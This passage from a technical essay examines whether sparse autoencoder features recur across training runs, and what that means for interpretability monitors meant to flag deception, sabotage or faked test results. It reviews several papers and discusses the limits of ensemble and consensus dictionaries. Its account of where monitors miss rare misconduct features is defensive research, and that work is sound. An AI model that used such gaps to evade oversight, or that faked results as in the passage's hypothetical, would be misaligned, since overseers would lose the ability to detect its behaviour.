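A control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues supports this. They trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, a model that has learned nothing. The features could still get high scores for their automatic labels, but the share of features that were stable across runs collapsed. The problem was therefore detectable by comparing runs but not from the label scores.

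Paulo and Belrose concluded from the variation that a dictionary is only a useful decomposition. Song and colleagues reply that such a decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable. They accept that early exploration can rely on a single run, but ask researchers to measure stability when they present a claim as scientifically robust.

Proponents of this view say very little about safety. They list safety verification once as a use that calls for a defined and tested level of stability, along with claims about causation and claims to have found a model's canonical features. They don't argue that an unstable feature makes a worse alarm.

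Their argument does apply to some uses of a monitor, such as outside checks. Suppose an auditor trains a second dictionary to check a company's "sabotage" feature and can't find it. If genuine features reappear 75% of the time and artifacts 5% of the time, this failure multiplies the odds that the feature is an artifact by 3.8 (0.95 / 0.25). If better training made genuine features reappear 98% of the time, the same failure would multiply the odds by 47.5. Claims that something is absent also depend on different training runs finding the same features. A developer might report that no deception feature was active in a million transcripts, but this is weak evidence if another seed would have produced a deception feature that was active in some of them.

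### A measure of agreement

Song and colleagues propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries A and A′ with n features each, it is

PW-MCC(A, A′) = (1/n) · max Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ⱼ)|

The sum runs over the pairs in a one-to-one matching, and the maximum is over all such matchings. The result is the average cosine similarity, ignoring signs, under the best matching.

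In the previous section's example of two runs, both pairs in the best matching had a cosine of 0.80, so the PW-MCC is 0.80. The PW-MCC is also 0.80 if run A learned (1, 0) and (0, 1) and run B learned (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), because the best matching then has cosines of 1.00 and 0.60. With the usual threshold of 0.7, the runs share all of their features in the first case and half in the second.

Ignoring signs makes the measure slightly overstate how well SAE features match. It counts the directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0) as a perfect match, but SAE coefficients are normally zero or positive, so two such features would respond to opposite activations.

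### When theory guarantees a unique dictionary

Song and colleagues argue that convergence is a realistic aim because, under certain conditions, only one dictionary fits the data. The main condition is that the dictionary's spark must be greater than 2k, where k is the number of features active at once. The spark is the smallest number of the dictionary's directions that can be linearly dependent, meaning that at least one is a combination of the others. If two different combinations of k features gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would produce a linearly dependent set of at most 2k directions, which the spark condition rules out.

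In the toy model, any two of the three directions are independent, but all three together are dependent, since 5 × "hunting for the answer key" equals 3 × "files" plus 4 × "grading". The spark is therefore 3. The condition holds for k = 1, which requires a spark above 2, but fails for k = 2, which requires a spark above 4. With k = 2, the activation (3, 4) has two explanations.

Uniqueness also requires perfect reconstruction with at most k features, and sufficiently varied data. Any two dictionaries that meet all the conditions are the same except for the order and scale of their features. Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes towards these conditions, because it fixes k exactly and minimises reconstruction error.

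Real SAEs are far from meeting these conditions. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, TopK dictionaries leave about 11% of the variance unexplained. The theorem that Song and colleagues adapt guarantees uniqueness for a suitable set of k · C(n, k)² activations, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. For 16,384 features and k = 20, this is about 10¹³³, but they trained their own SAEs on 5 × 10⁸ tokens. Far fewer activations might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee uniqueness in that case.

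The model's own features may also violate the spark condition, as they do in Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic dictionary, where twenty features lie in one plane. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3, but with eight features active the condition requires a spark greater than 16.

### From 0.97 to 0.80

Song and colleagues first tested the theory on synthetic data. They drew 16 random directions in 8 dimensions and made 50,000 artificial activations, each from three of the directions. A TopK SAE with the right dictionary size and the right k recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE with an L1 penalty. Runs that recovered the true directions better also agreed more with each other, so the researchers use PW-MCC when the true directions are unknown.

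In eight dimensions, a random direction's best match among 16 others has an absolute cosine of about 0.68, though one-to-one pairing lowers this somewhat. With a score of 0.63, the L1 dictionary may therefore have recovered almost nothing, while the 0.97 is far above chance.

Agreement depended on how closely the dictionary size matched the number of true features. With 160 dictionary features for 80 true ones, agreement with the truth was 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. The spare features gave each run several good candidates for the same true direction, and different runs learned different ones. With 80 dictionary features for 800 true ones, the figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60. A language model probably has many more concepts than any dictionary has features, so the last case may be the most realistic.

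For the test on real activations, Song and colleagues trained several types of SAE, with 16,384 features on Pythia 160M and 65,536 on Gemma 2 2B. For each type, they tried a range of sparsity settings and kept the setting with the highest PW-MCC. The table gives the results for five types.

| SAE type | How it limits active features | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | keeps the k largest coefficients for each token | 0.82 | 0.79 |
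| BatchTopK | keeps the largest coefficients across a batch of tokens | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | as above, with smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | zeroes a coefficient unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard | penalises the sum of the coefficients (L1) | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The headline figure of 0.80 comes from the TopK values. These are the best of several settings, selected using the same measure that is being reported, so an engineer who tunes for reconstruction should expect lower values. On Pythia, the best k was 20, the smallest value tried.

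Feature pairs with high cosines tended to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues had one language model describe the features and another rate the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above about 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

Rare features matched least well. In the Pythia TopK dictionaries, the 33 most active features had an average cosine of 0.96 with their matches, while the 127 that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens averaged 0.51. A feature for a rare kind of misconduct could easily fall in the second group, so the average of 0.80 may overstate the agreement for features on a watch list. Song and colleagues call for work on features that are infrequent but potentially critical.

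### How 0.80 fits with 30%

Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of features were shared between two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B. This can be consistent with the average similarity of 0.80, because the 30% is the share of features whose similarity exceeds a threshold. If a third of the pairs had a cosine similarity of 1.0 and the rest had 0.7, the average would be 0.80, but only a third of the pairs would exceed 0.7.

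However, the choice of measure can't explain the whole gap. About 83% of the pairs in Song and colleagues' Pythia dictionaries had cosines above 0.58. Their breakdown of the cosines, together with the average of 0.82, implies that roughly half or more of the pairs were above 0.7.

Some of the remaining gap comes from Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, which also covers the encoder. The dictionaries also differ. The Llama ones had 131,000 features and were trained on the output of an MLP in a much larger model, while the Pythia ones had 16,384 features and were trained on the residual stream. Song and colleagues also tuned theirs for agreement. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, so size probably matters a good deal, but we can't determine from the two papers how much each factor contributes.

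They also disagree about which type of SAE is most reproducible. Song and colleagues rank TopK first and L1 last, and they cite the 30% as a result for standard SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that L1 dictionaries overlap more than TopK ones, and Gerasimov and colleagues agree. Dead features may explain part of the disagreement. Many features in Song and colleagues' L1 dictionaries rarely fired, so training did little to align them across runs, and each one lowered the average.

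### Changing how a single dictionary trains

Researchers have tried several ways of making training more reproducible. One is the archetypal SAE, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025 and tested on large vision models. It requires each direction to be a mixture of archetypes, which are reference points derived from the activations. This limits how much the directions can vary between runs with different random starts. The drawback is that some useful directions may not be mixtures of archetypes. Song and colleagues warn that such constraints may sacrifice representational power for stability, though they give no figure for the loss.

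Weight regularization makes a smaller change to the loss. It adds a penalty on large encoder and decoder weights:

λ_w · (‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

Training often also fixes the length of every decoder direction. The decoder term is then constant, so the penalty acts only on the encoder, and features that contribute little to reconstruction shrink towards zero.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that, in TopK dictionaries on Pythia 70M, weight regularization raised the share of live features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict standard from under 2% to about 35%. It also raised the success rate of steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to change the model's output, from 6.3% to 13.0% of attempts.

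But the penalty killed about 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 live at k = 40, compared with 16,384 without it. The proportion of shared features rose from 2% to 35%, but their number rose only from about 330 to about 600. The paper suggests that much of the benefit comes from the smaller effective dictionary, but it doesn't include the obvious control, an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features.

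The starting point was also unusually poor, with fewer than 10% of the unregularized features having a match above 0.7. Lim and colleagues reported 64% for dictionaries on a model of the same size. Some of the gain may therefore come from fixing a training recipe that wasn't working well. The lost features are a serious concern for a monitor, because features for rare dangers could easily be among them.

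A third method gives the features a fixed order. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, build on the Matryoshka SAE, which trains a few nested dictionaries at once. The smallest might contain the first 128 features, and it has to reconstruct the activations as well as it can without the others. Wang and colleagues' ordered SAE extends this to every possible cut-off:

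L = Σ p(ℓ) · ‖X − D Λ_ℓ TopK(Z)‖²

Here X holds the activations, Z the coefficients, Λ_ℓ sets all coefficients after the first ℓ to zero, and p(ℓ) is the weight on that cut-off. The first features appear in most of the terms, so training puts the most useful features first.

Wang and colleagues prove that the best solution recovers the true features in order of frequency. The proof assumes the spark condition, under which the dictionary is already unique apart from order and scale. A fixed order would be convenient for engineers because each feature would keep the same number from run to run, but a matching algorithm can already pair the features. Wang and colleagues also expect ordering to help determine which mixture of features a run learns. This would be more valuable, but their theorem doesn't establish it.

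In a synthetic test with 100 true features in 80 dimensions, the ordered SAE raised average agreement between runs to 0.66, from 0.57 for an ordinary TopK SAE, and agreement with the true features to 0.81, from 0.48. The results on language models were weaker. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 features, the ordered SAE's early features were more stable than those of the Matryoshka SAEs, but its average stability over the whole dictionary was lower. Its advantage over a Matryoshka SAE with random cut-offs disappeared between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features. On Pythia 70M, the advantage disappeared after about 128 features. Ordered training also takes more compute and gives slightly worse reconstructions.

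Both comparisons on language models used Matryoshka SAEs as the baseline. Song and colleagues found that these did much worse than plain TopK SAEs, so an improvement over them in the early features doesn't show that ordering beats plain TopK.

Wang and colleagues also trained pairs of ordered SAEs on different text with the same seed. Agreement over the full dictionary was about 0.8, they suspect because later features barely moved from their random starting points. Sharing a seed can make dictionaries agree without providing evidence about the model, which is why Song and colleagues ask for agreement between independent runs.

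The last method changes the text used to train the SAE. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that SAEs learn unstable features from text that the model doesn't handle well. They gave each model only the start-of-text token, had it generate about 100 million tokens, and trained the SAE on the result.

Using the model's own text helped when the alternative was a kind of text the model hadn't trained on. For Pythia 2.8B, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, the share of features with a match above 0.7 was 29% using the model's own text, 22% using each of two instruction datasets and 13% using a third. For Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text and two of the three datasets all gave about 71%.

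Web text usually did better. Cho and colleagues compared the method with two web-based collections, the Pile and FineWeb:

| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

Features recurred more with the model's own text than with a web collection in only one of the ten comparisons, and with two seeds per setting the small differences may not mean much. Using the model's own text also meant that fewer features fired often on random token sequences in five of seven models, and that classifiers built on the SAE's features were more accurate in 12 of 18 tests. But it is a poor substitute for varied text in making features recur, and it may contain few examples of the rare conduct that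 a monitor is meant to catch.

The decline from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B is more worrying than the differences between columns, because monitors are most needed on large models. But the decline doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the SAEs for the larger models had only slightly more training data, if any, and features need more data to stabilize than reconstruction does.

### What stability costs in reconstruction

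If the most reproducible dictionaries also reconstruct activations worse, engineers who insist on reproducibility may be discarding information. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. As before, an unstable feature reappears in at most 5% of runs and a stable one in at least 95%.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
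| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

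Almost none of the L1 dictionary's features are unstable, compared with nearly 10% for a TopK dictionary with about the same number of active features. But the L1 dictionary leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, while the TopK dictionary leaves 10.8%. The same trade-off appears among TopK dictionaries, where each increase in k improves reconstruction but makes more features unstable.

This is a problem for anyone who wants reproducibility first, because a monitor that reads only the SAE's coefficients misses the unexplained part of an activation. The missing six percentage points might contain nothing the monitor needs, but they could include the only trace of a rare kind of deception.

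The trade-off looks different if we hold reconstruction constant instead of sparsity. L1 with 91 active features explains almost as much variance as TopK with 32 (0.856 and 0.862), and its unstable share is 0.6%, compared with 5.3% for TopK. But it uses nearly three times as many features per token, which makes each activation harder to interpret.

JumpReLU involves a much smaller tradeoff. With 93 active features, it explains 90.2% of the variance, the same as TopK with 80, but only 3.8% of JumpReLU's features are unstable, compared with 11.8% of TopK's. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of k, also has fewer unstable features than TopK at equal reconstruction. It explains 87.6% of the variance, which is between the TopK results for k = 32 and k = 48. At that level, we would expect about 7% of TopK's features to be unstable, compared with 2.8% of HierarchicalTopK's.

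So a defender of reproducibility can reply that better training methods can shift the trade-off. That is a good reply for this layer of GPT-2, but it may not hold for other models. In Song and colleagues' tests, JumpReLU agreed across runs much less than TopK did on Pythia 160M, and slightly less on Gemma 2 2B. Even on GPT-2, only about 60% of JumpReLU's features were stable, so engineers who switched to it would still have many features that fail to reappear in some runs.

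Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several independently trained dictionaries, which raised stability with no apparent loss of reconstruction quality. They note that this doesn't show that a single training run could achieve the same.

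## The view that several dictionaries should be combined

Another response to the variation between runs is to keep the dictionaries from several runs, which gives engineers more features to choose from when the runs find different ones. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) propose training several SAEs on the same activations and treating them as an ensemble, a group of models that process the same input and produce a joint output. The idea comes from supervised learning, where a group of varied classifiers often predicts better than any of its members.

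### Averaging the outputs keeps every feature

Averaging works for classifiers because each one gives a single prediction. An SAE gives both a reconstruction and a list of coefficients, and a monitor needs the coefficients. Gadgil and colleagues define the ensemble by its reconstruction, a weighted sum over J SAEs:

ĥ = α₁ĥ₁ + α₂ĥ₂ + … + α_J ĥ_J

Each reconstruction has the form ĥⱼ = bⱼ + Dⱼzⱼ, where Dⱼ holds the directions of dictionary j and zⱼ its coefficients. Substituting this gives

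ĥ = b + [D₁ D₂ … D_J] · (α₁z₁, α₂z₂, …, α_J z_J)

where b is the weighted sum of the offsets. The result has the same form as one large SAE, whose dictionary contains every direction from all J dictionaries. Averaging the reconstructions therefore never merges two features into one. It puts the dictionaries side by side and rescales their coefficients.

Suppose run A in the toy model learned only "hunting for the answer key", and reconstructs (3, 4) as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Run B learned "files" and "grading", and reconstructs it as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1). With a weight of one half each, the ensemble gives

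2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1.5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 4)

All three features are now active, so the specific feature no longer hides that the model is dealing with files. But each coefficient is half its original value. If the alarm for "hunting for the answer key" had a threshold of 4, run A's coefficient of 5 would trigger it alone, but the ensemble's 2.5 would not. A monitor can avoid this by reading the unscaled coefficients, since it doesn't need the joint reconstruction.

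### Bagging and boosting

Gadgil and colleagues test two ways of building an ensemble. The simpler one is naive bagging:

1. Train J SAEs on the same activations with the same settings but different seeds.
2. Run all of them on each new activation.
3. Average the reconstructions, with a weight of 1/J each, and keep all the features.

Ordinary bagging also gives each model a different random sample of the data. Gadgil and colleagues leave this out, partly to isolate the effect of the seed and partly because resampling such large datasets takes too much memory and storage.

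Boosting trains the SAEs one after another:

1. Train the first SAE on the activations.
2. Subtract its reconstruction from each activation, which leaves a residual.
3. Train the next SAE on the residuals, subtract its reconstruction, and repeat until there are J SAEs.
4. Add up all the reconstructions.

The two methods reduce different parts of the error. For a given activation h, let m be the average reconstruction over all possible seeds. The expected error of one SAE is then

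‖h − m‖² + E‖ĥ − m‖²

The left-hand term is the bias, the error all runs share, and the right-hand term is the variance, the error that comes from using one particular seed. Averaging J independent runs divides the variance by J and leaves the bias unchanged. Boosting targets the bias, because each new SAE trains on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct. Its mathematical justification is weaker, since the proof assumes that boosting can fit the training activations almost perfectly and that this fit generalizes to new ones. Gadgil and colleagues call the result unsurprising under those assumptions.

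We can estimate how much bagging can reduce error from the measured errors of one SAE and of eight bagged together. If a single SAE has error B + V, where B is the part that bagging doesn't reduce, then eight have error B + V/8, and the two measurements determine B and V.

| Model | Error of one SAE | Error of eight, bagged | Estimated error with unlimited SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GELU-1L | 41.7 | 35.1 | 34.2 |
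| Pythia 160M | 33.0 | 24.7 | 23.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 716.7 | 234.1 | 165.2 |

On Gemma 2 2B, most of a single SAE's error comes from the choice of seed, so bagging removes a lot of it. On Pythia 160M, about 71% of the error would remain no matter how many SAEs the engineers averaged, and averaging eight already brings it close to that limit.

Boosting has no such limit, but it can reduce the error without finding the feature a monitor needs. Suppose the first SAE in the toy model learned "files" and "grading" and can use only one feature at a time. It reconstructs (3, 4) as 4 × "grading", which leaves the residual (3, 0). The residual's dot product is 3 with "files" and only 1.8 with "hunting for the answer key", so the second SAE is more likely to learn "files". If it does, the two SAEs together reconstruct (3, 4) perfectly, but neither has a feature for "hunting for the answer key".

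Boosted dictionaries are also harder to maintain than bagged ones, because engineers can replace the members of a bagged ensemble one at a time. If they retrain the first SAE in a boosted ensemble, its residuals change, and the later SAEs no longer fit them.

### Eight SAEs against one large one

Eight dictionaries have more features than one, which could by itself explain any advantage of an ensemble. Gadgil and colleagues therefore compared each ensemble of eight with an expanded SAE, a single SAE with as many features as all eight together. They matched the expanded SAE's sparsity to that of the boosted ensemble.

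Gadgil and colleagues ran the comparison on GELU-1L (one layer, about three million parameters), Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. The base SAEs had about 16,000 features and the expanded ones about 130,000, and all were trained on 800 million tokens. To measure stability, they took each feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature from four other runs and averaged these values over the features. The supplement also gives the figures for a single base SAE.

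| | Gemma 2 2B: explained variance | Gemma 2 2B: stability | Pythia 160M: explained variance | Pythia 160M: stability | GELU-1L: explained variance | GELU-1L: stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single base SAE | 0.920 | 0.581 | 0.906 | 0.677 | 0.875 | 0.705 |
| Expanded SAE | 0.948 | 0.268 | 0.987 | 0.204 | 0.946 | 0.372 |
| Eight, bagged | 0.974 | 0.633 | 0.929 | 0.731 | 0.895 | 0.745 |
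| Eight, boosted | 0.995 | 0.583 | 0.998 | 0.680 | 0.961 | 0.707 |

Boosting beat the expanded SAE on both measures for all three models. Bagging was much more stable than the expanded SAE, but it reconstructed worse on the two smaller models. Gadgil and colleagues conclude that an ensemble's benefit doesn't come only from having more features.

The near-perfect reconstructions are relevant to the worry that a single dictionary might discard the only trace of a rare danger. On Gemma 2 2B, boosting left less than a tenth of a single SAE's error. But the ensembles use many more features per token. On Pythia 160M, each SAE keeps 128 coefficients, so eight of them can use up to 1,024 features to reconstruct an activation of 768 numbers. With that many coefficients, a very good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features correspond to concepts.

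Ensembles also take more compute. On one H100 GPU, training for Gemma 2 2B took about 11 hours for a single SAE, 60 for the expanded one, 89 for eight bagged SAEs and 125 for eight boosted ones. With eight GPUs, engineers could train the bagged SAEs in the time of one, but they would have to train the boosted SAEs one after another.

### What the stability gain shows

The expanded SAE is a poor baseline for stability because larger dictionaries tend to overlap less across runs. Most of the ensembles' apparent advantage disappears when they are compared with the single base SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, stability is 0.581 for the base SAE, 0.633 with bagging and 0.583 with boosting.

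The way Gadgil and colleagues measure stability can account for all of the gain from bagging. Every feature in a bagged ensemble comes from an ordinary SAE, and combining it with other features doesn't change its direction. Bagging does increase the number of candidates for a match. They look for the best match to a single SAE's feature in four other SAEs, but for an ensemble's feature they look in four other ensembles, which contain 32 SAEs in total. If they had compared the single SAE with the same 32, its expected score would have been the same as the ensemble's.

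So bagging doesn't make any feature more reproducible. The higher score does show better coverage, meaning that a larger collection is more likely to contain a close match for a given feature.

Boosting gained almost nothing even though it also had eight times as many candidates. This suggests that the later SAEs' features recur less often than those of the first. Gadgil and colleagues likewise expect boosting to produce more specific, low-level features, with some loss of stability. In one of their Pythia 160M examples, the first SAE had a feature for programming terms in general, and the last had one for particular terms such as "syntax error" and "Java".

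The expanded SAEs may also have trained badly. On Pythia 160M, the expanded SAE's features had an average best cosine similarity of only 0.204 with the half a million candidates in the four other runs, compared with about 0.17 for a random direction. Many of its features probably stayed close to their random starting points.

A large dictionary can do better than this. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries with 65,536 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the layer that Gadgil and colleagues used. About 48% of the features had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of the other runs. Even if all the other features had a best cosine of zero, the average would be about 0.34, above the expanded SAE's 0.268. The comparison isn't exact, because those dictionaries were half as large and of a different type, but a better-trained expanded SAE would probably have narrowed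 the gap.

### Finding concepts with an ensemble

Stability and reconstruction are useful for monitoring only if they improve detection. Gadgil and colleagues tested this on four tasks: identifying whether an Amazon review is positive, which programming language a file is in, what topic a news article covers, and which language a European Parliament document is in.

For each concept, they averaged every feature's coefficient over each text. They chose the feature whose average differed most between training texts with and without the concept, trained a classifier on that feature alone, and measured its accuracy on new texts. An engineer using contrastive pairs would choose a feature for a watch list in much the same way. The table shows the results on Pythia 70M, with 95% confidence intervals.

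| Task | Single base SAE | Expanded SAE | Eight, bagged | Eight, boosted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 0.618 ± 0.030 | 0.600 ± 0.032 | 0.631 ± 0.036 | 0.624 ± 0.037 |
| Programming language | 0.711 ± 0.020 | 0.682 ± 0.025 | 0.715 ± 0.012 | 0.682 ± 0.021 |
| News topic | 0.733 ± 0.021 | 0.746 ± 0.021 | 0.742 ± 0.037 | 0.759 ± 0.021 |
| Document language | 0.938 ± 0.016 | 0.942 ± 0.009 | 0.943 ± 0.016 | 0.920 ± 0.015 |

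Bagging beats the single SAE by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, but the intervals within each row overlap or touch, so these results alone don't establish that an ensemble helps.

The case for bagging is stronger when we include the larger models. Bagging also had a higher average than the single SAE on every task with Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, so it had the higher average in all twelve comparisons. The largest gain was in sentiment accuracy on Gemma 2 2B, which rose from 0.797 to 0.883. Most of the intervals still overlap, and the twelve comparisons aren't independent, but the consistent direction suggests a small real benefit. A likely reason is that eight dictionaries often contain several versions of the same feature, and the selection step can choose the best one.

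Near-copies become a problem when engineers choose several features by rank. Using the five best features for each concept instead of one, the bagged ensemble on Pythia 70M did worse than a single SAE on all four tasks. It scored 0.728 against the single SAE's 0.805 on programming languages, and 0.783 against 0.851 on news topics. The five best features in a bagged ensemble are probably often versions of one feature, so the other four add little. Engineers who fill a short watch list from an ensemble should remove duplicates first. Boosting avoided the problem and did about as well as the single SAE when both used five features.

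Gadgil and colleagues also tested whether an ensemble can help remove a gender bias. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They then used each SAE or ensemble to find the 20 features most closely linked to gender, set those features to zero and trained the classifier again. The score is

(accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy)

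The unbiased accuracy comes from a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 0 means removing the features didn't help, and 1 means it removed the whole effect of the bias.

On Pythia 70M, bagging scored 0.021, below the single SAE (0.039), the expanded SAE (0.047) and boosting (0.066). Gadgil and colleagues suggest that bagging did worse because the ensemble contained more than 20 features related to gender, so some remained active after 20 were removed. If every gender feature had a near-copy in all eight dictionaries, removing 20 features would eliminate only two or three distinct ones.

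The results on larger models are mixed. On Pythia 160M, bagging beat the single SAE for all four pairs of professions that Gadgil and colleagues tested, scoring 0.700 against 0.626 for professors and nurses. But in a related test on the same model, which also involved removing selected features, bagging scored 0.016 and the single SAE scored 0.264. Near-copies would explain bagging's low score in the related test better than they would explain its advantage on the profession pairs.

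A leftover copy of a feature does no harm in a monitor that only reads activations, because it is active when the original is and can still trigger an alert. Copies matter more when engineers remove features to test whether they cause a behaviour, because an overlooked copy can sustain the behaviour and make the removed feature look irrelevant.

### Union and consensus

Engineers can combine dictionaries by taking a union, which widens coverage by keeping every feature that any run found, or a consensus, which keeps only the features that several runs found and so filters out those that depend on one seed. Gadgil and colleagues' two methods both produce unions.

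The pooled dictionary of Gerasimov and colleagues is a consensus. They built it from TopK dictionaries for layer 7 of GPT-2 in five steps:

1. Train several SAEs with different seeds.
2. Go through all their features one by one, and add each to a pool unless its cosine with a feature already there is 0.7 or more.
3. For each feature in the pool, estimate how often it reappears across the runs.
4. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 features that reappear most often.
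5. Train it briefly, on about two million tokens.

The new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. A modest number of source dictionaries was enough, and even with four, most selected features had a high chance of reappearing. When Gerasimov and colleagues instead selected the features that reappeared least often, the resulting dictionary reconstructed activations worse than an SAE trained just as briefly from random weights.

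The pooled dictionary scored about the same as a standard one on four common tests of SAE quality, so the filtering had little effect on ordinary tasks. It did slightly better at detecting a concept with a single feature (0.673 against 0.656) and at getting accurate automatic labels (0.850 against 0.818). It did slightly worse on the two tests that involve removing features (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107).

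The brief training partly undid the filtering. Every selected feature had originally reappeared in at least about 30% of runs, but during training some drifted towards directions that rarely reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that such directions help reconstruction and aren't just random artifacts. If so, requiring a strict consensus discards some useful information.

The consensus also relies only on the directions of features, which can be misleading. Working with vision models, Li made copies of SAEs that kept every direction but exchanged the encoder weights, which determine when each feature is active. Every feature then had a perfect match by cosine similarity, but removing the match never had nearly the same effect as removing the original. Independently trained SAEs are unlikely to be scrambled this badly, but checking that matched features fire on the same tokens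 would make a consensus safer for monitoring.

### A feature that only one run found

Suppose a model has an internal signal for faking test results. The signal appears about once per million tokens, and only one of nine dictionary training runs produces a feature for it.

A union of the dictionaries keeps the feature. Engineers can then find it with contrastive pairs, because this kind of search ranks features by how they respond to the concept, regardless of whether they recur across runs. But the union also keeps every artifact of every run. Eight dictionaries of 16,000 features give engineers almost 130,000 features to label or search. Some will respond to the contrastive pairs by chance, so engineers would need fresh examples to tell them from the real detector.

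The consensus drops the feature because it has no match in the other eight runs and ranks near the bottom of the pool. The brief training at the end is unlikely to bring it back, since two million tokens would contain only about two examples of the feature.

Whether it is reasonable to drop a feature found in one run but none of eight others depends on how often genuine features recur. Suppose an artifact has a 5% chance of appearing in each other run, so 66% of artifacts are missing from all eight. If genuine features had a 75% chance, almost none would be missing from all eight, and a feature's absence would multiply the odds that it is an artifact by more than 40,000. But if a rare genuine feature has only a 10% chance, 43% of such features would also be missing, and the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.5. Agreement between runs is therefore least informative about the rare features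 that a monitor may need most.

Engineers don't have to choose one method for the whole dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues first pool the features from several dictionaries, leaving out near-copies, and then select the most frequent ones. Engineers could search the full pool for dangerous concepts and treat how often each feature recurs as one piece of evidence about it. However, the pool keeps only the first copy of each feature, and the gains from bagging in concept detection probably came from choosing the best copy. It would be better to group the copies, test each one and keep the best detector.

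### How fast a union fills up

A union would be an easy solution if a few runs were enough to find nearly everything. The 42% overlap that Paulo and Belrose measured between two runs makes this look plausible. If every feature had a 42% chance of appearing in any other run, independently of the rest, the share missing from all eight other runs would be

(1 − 0.42)⁸ ≈ 0.013

or about 1%. Yet with nine runs, Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of features had no match in the other eight.

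The two figures are compatible only if some features recur much more often than others. For example, 35% of features might never recur while the other 65% recur about 65% of the time. The average would still be 42%, and nearly all the features missing from eight other runs would come from the group that never recurs. The true distribution is probably more gradual, because the measured share of missing features kept falling slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs.

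This greatly changes the size of a union of dictionaries. Their dictionaries had 32,768 features each. We can count a feature as new if it has no match in any earlier dictionary.

| | If every feature had a 42% chance | From the measured shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New features in the second dictionary | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| New features in the ninth dictionary | 420 | 11,500 |
| Total after nine dictionaries | 77,000 | at least 132,000 |

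The share of new features falls with each added dictionary, so the third to eighth must each add at least as many as the ninth. The total in the last column is therefore a minimum.

After nine runs, this union is still growing by more than a third of a dictionary per run. Many of the added features may be of little use to a monitor, since unstable features often respond to fragments of spelling. But engineers can't assume the union is complete, so they can't conclude that a concept missing from it is also missing from the model.

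If a particular feature has probability p of appearing in a run, a union of J dictionaries contains it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴶ.

| Chance of appearing in one run | Two dictionaries | Eight dictionaries | Dictionaries needed for a 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 94% | over 99.9% | 2 |
| 20% | 36% | 83% | 11 |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 45 |

A second dictionary is therefore worth training for features that a single run usually finds, and eight are useful for features that a single run finds one time in five. Even eight dictionaries will usually miss a feature that appears in one run in twenty. A dictionary may also be too small to learn a feature, which Anthropic suspected was why its SAE had none for awareness of a grader. In that case, training more dictionaries of the same size with different seeds may never produce the feature.

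The union would probably stop gaining new features after fewer dictionaries on models such as Gemma 2 2B, where Gerasimov and colleagues found few unstable features. Engineers can measure this for their own model by training a few dictionaries and counting the new features each one adds.

### The missing test on a safety task

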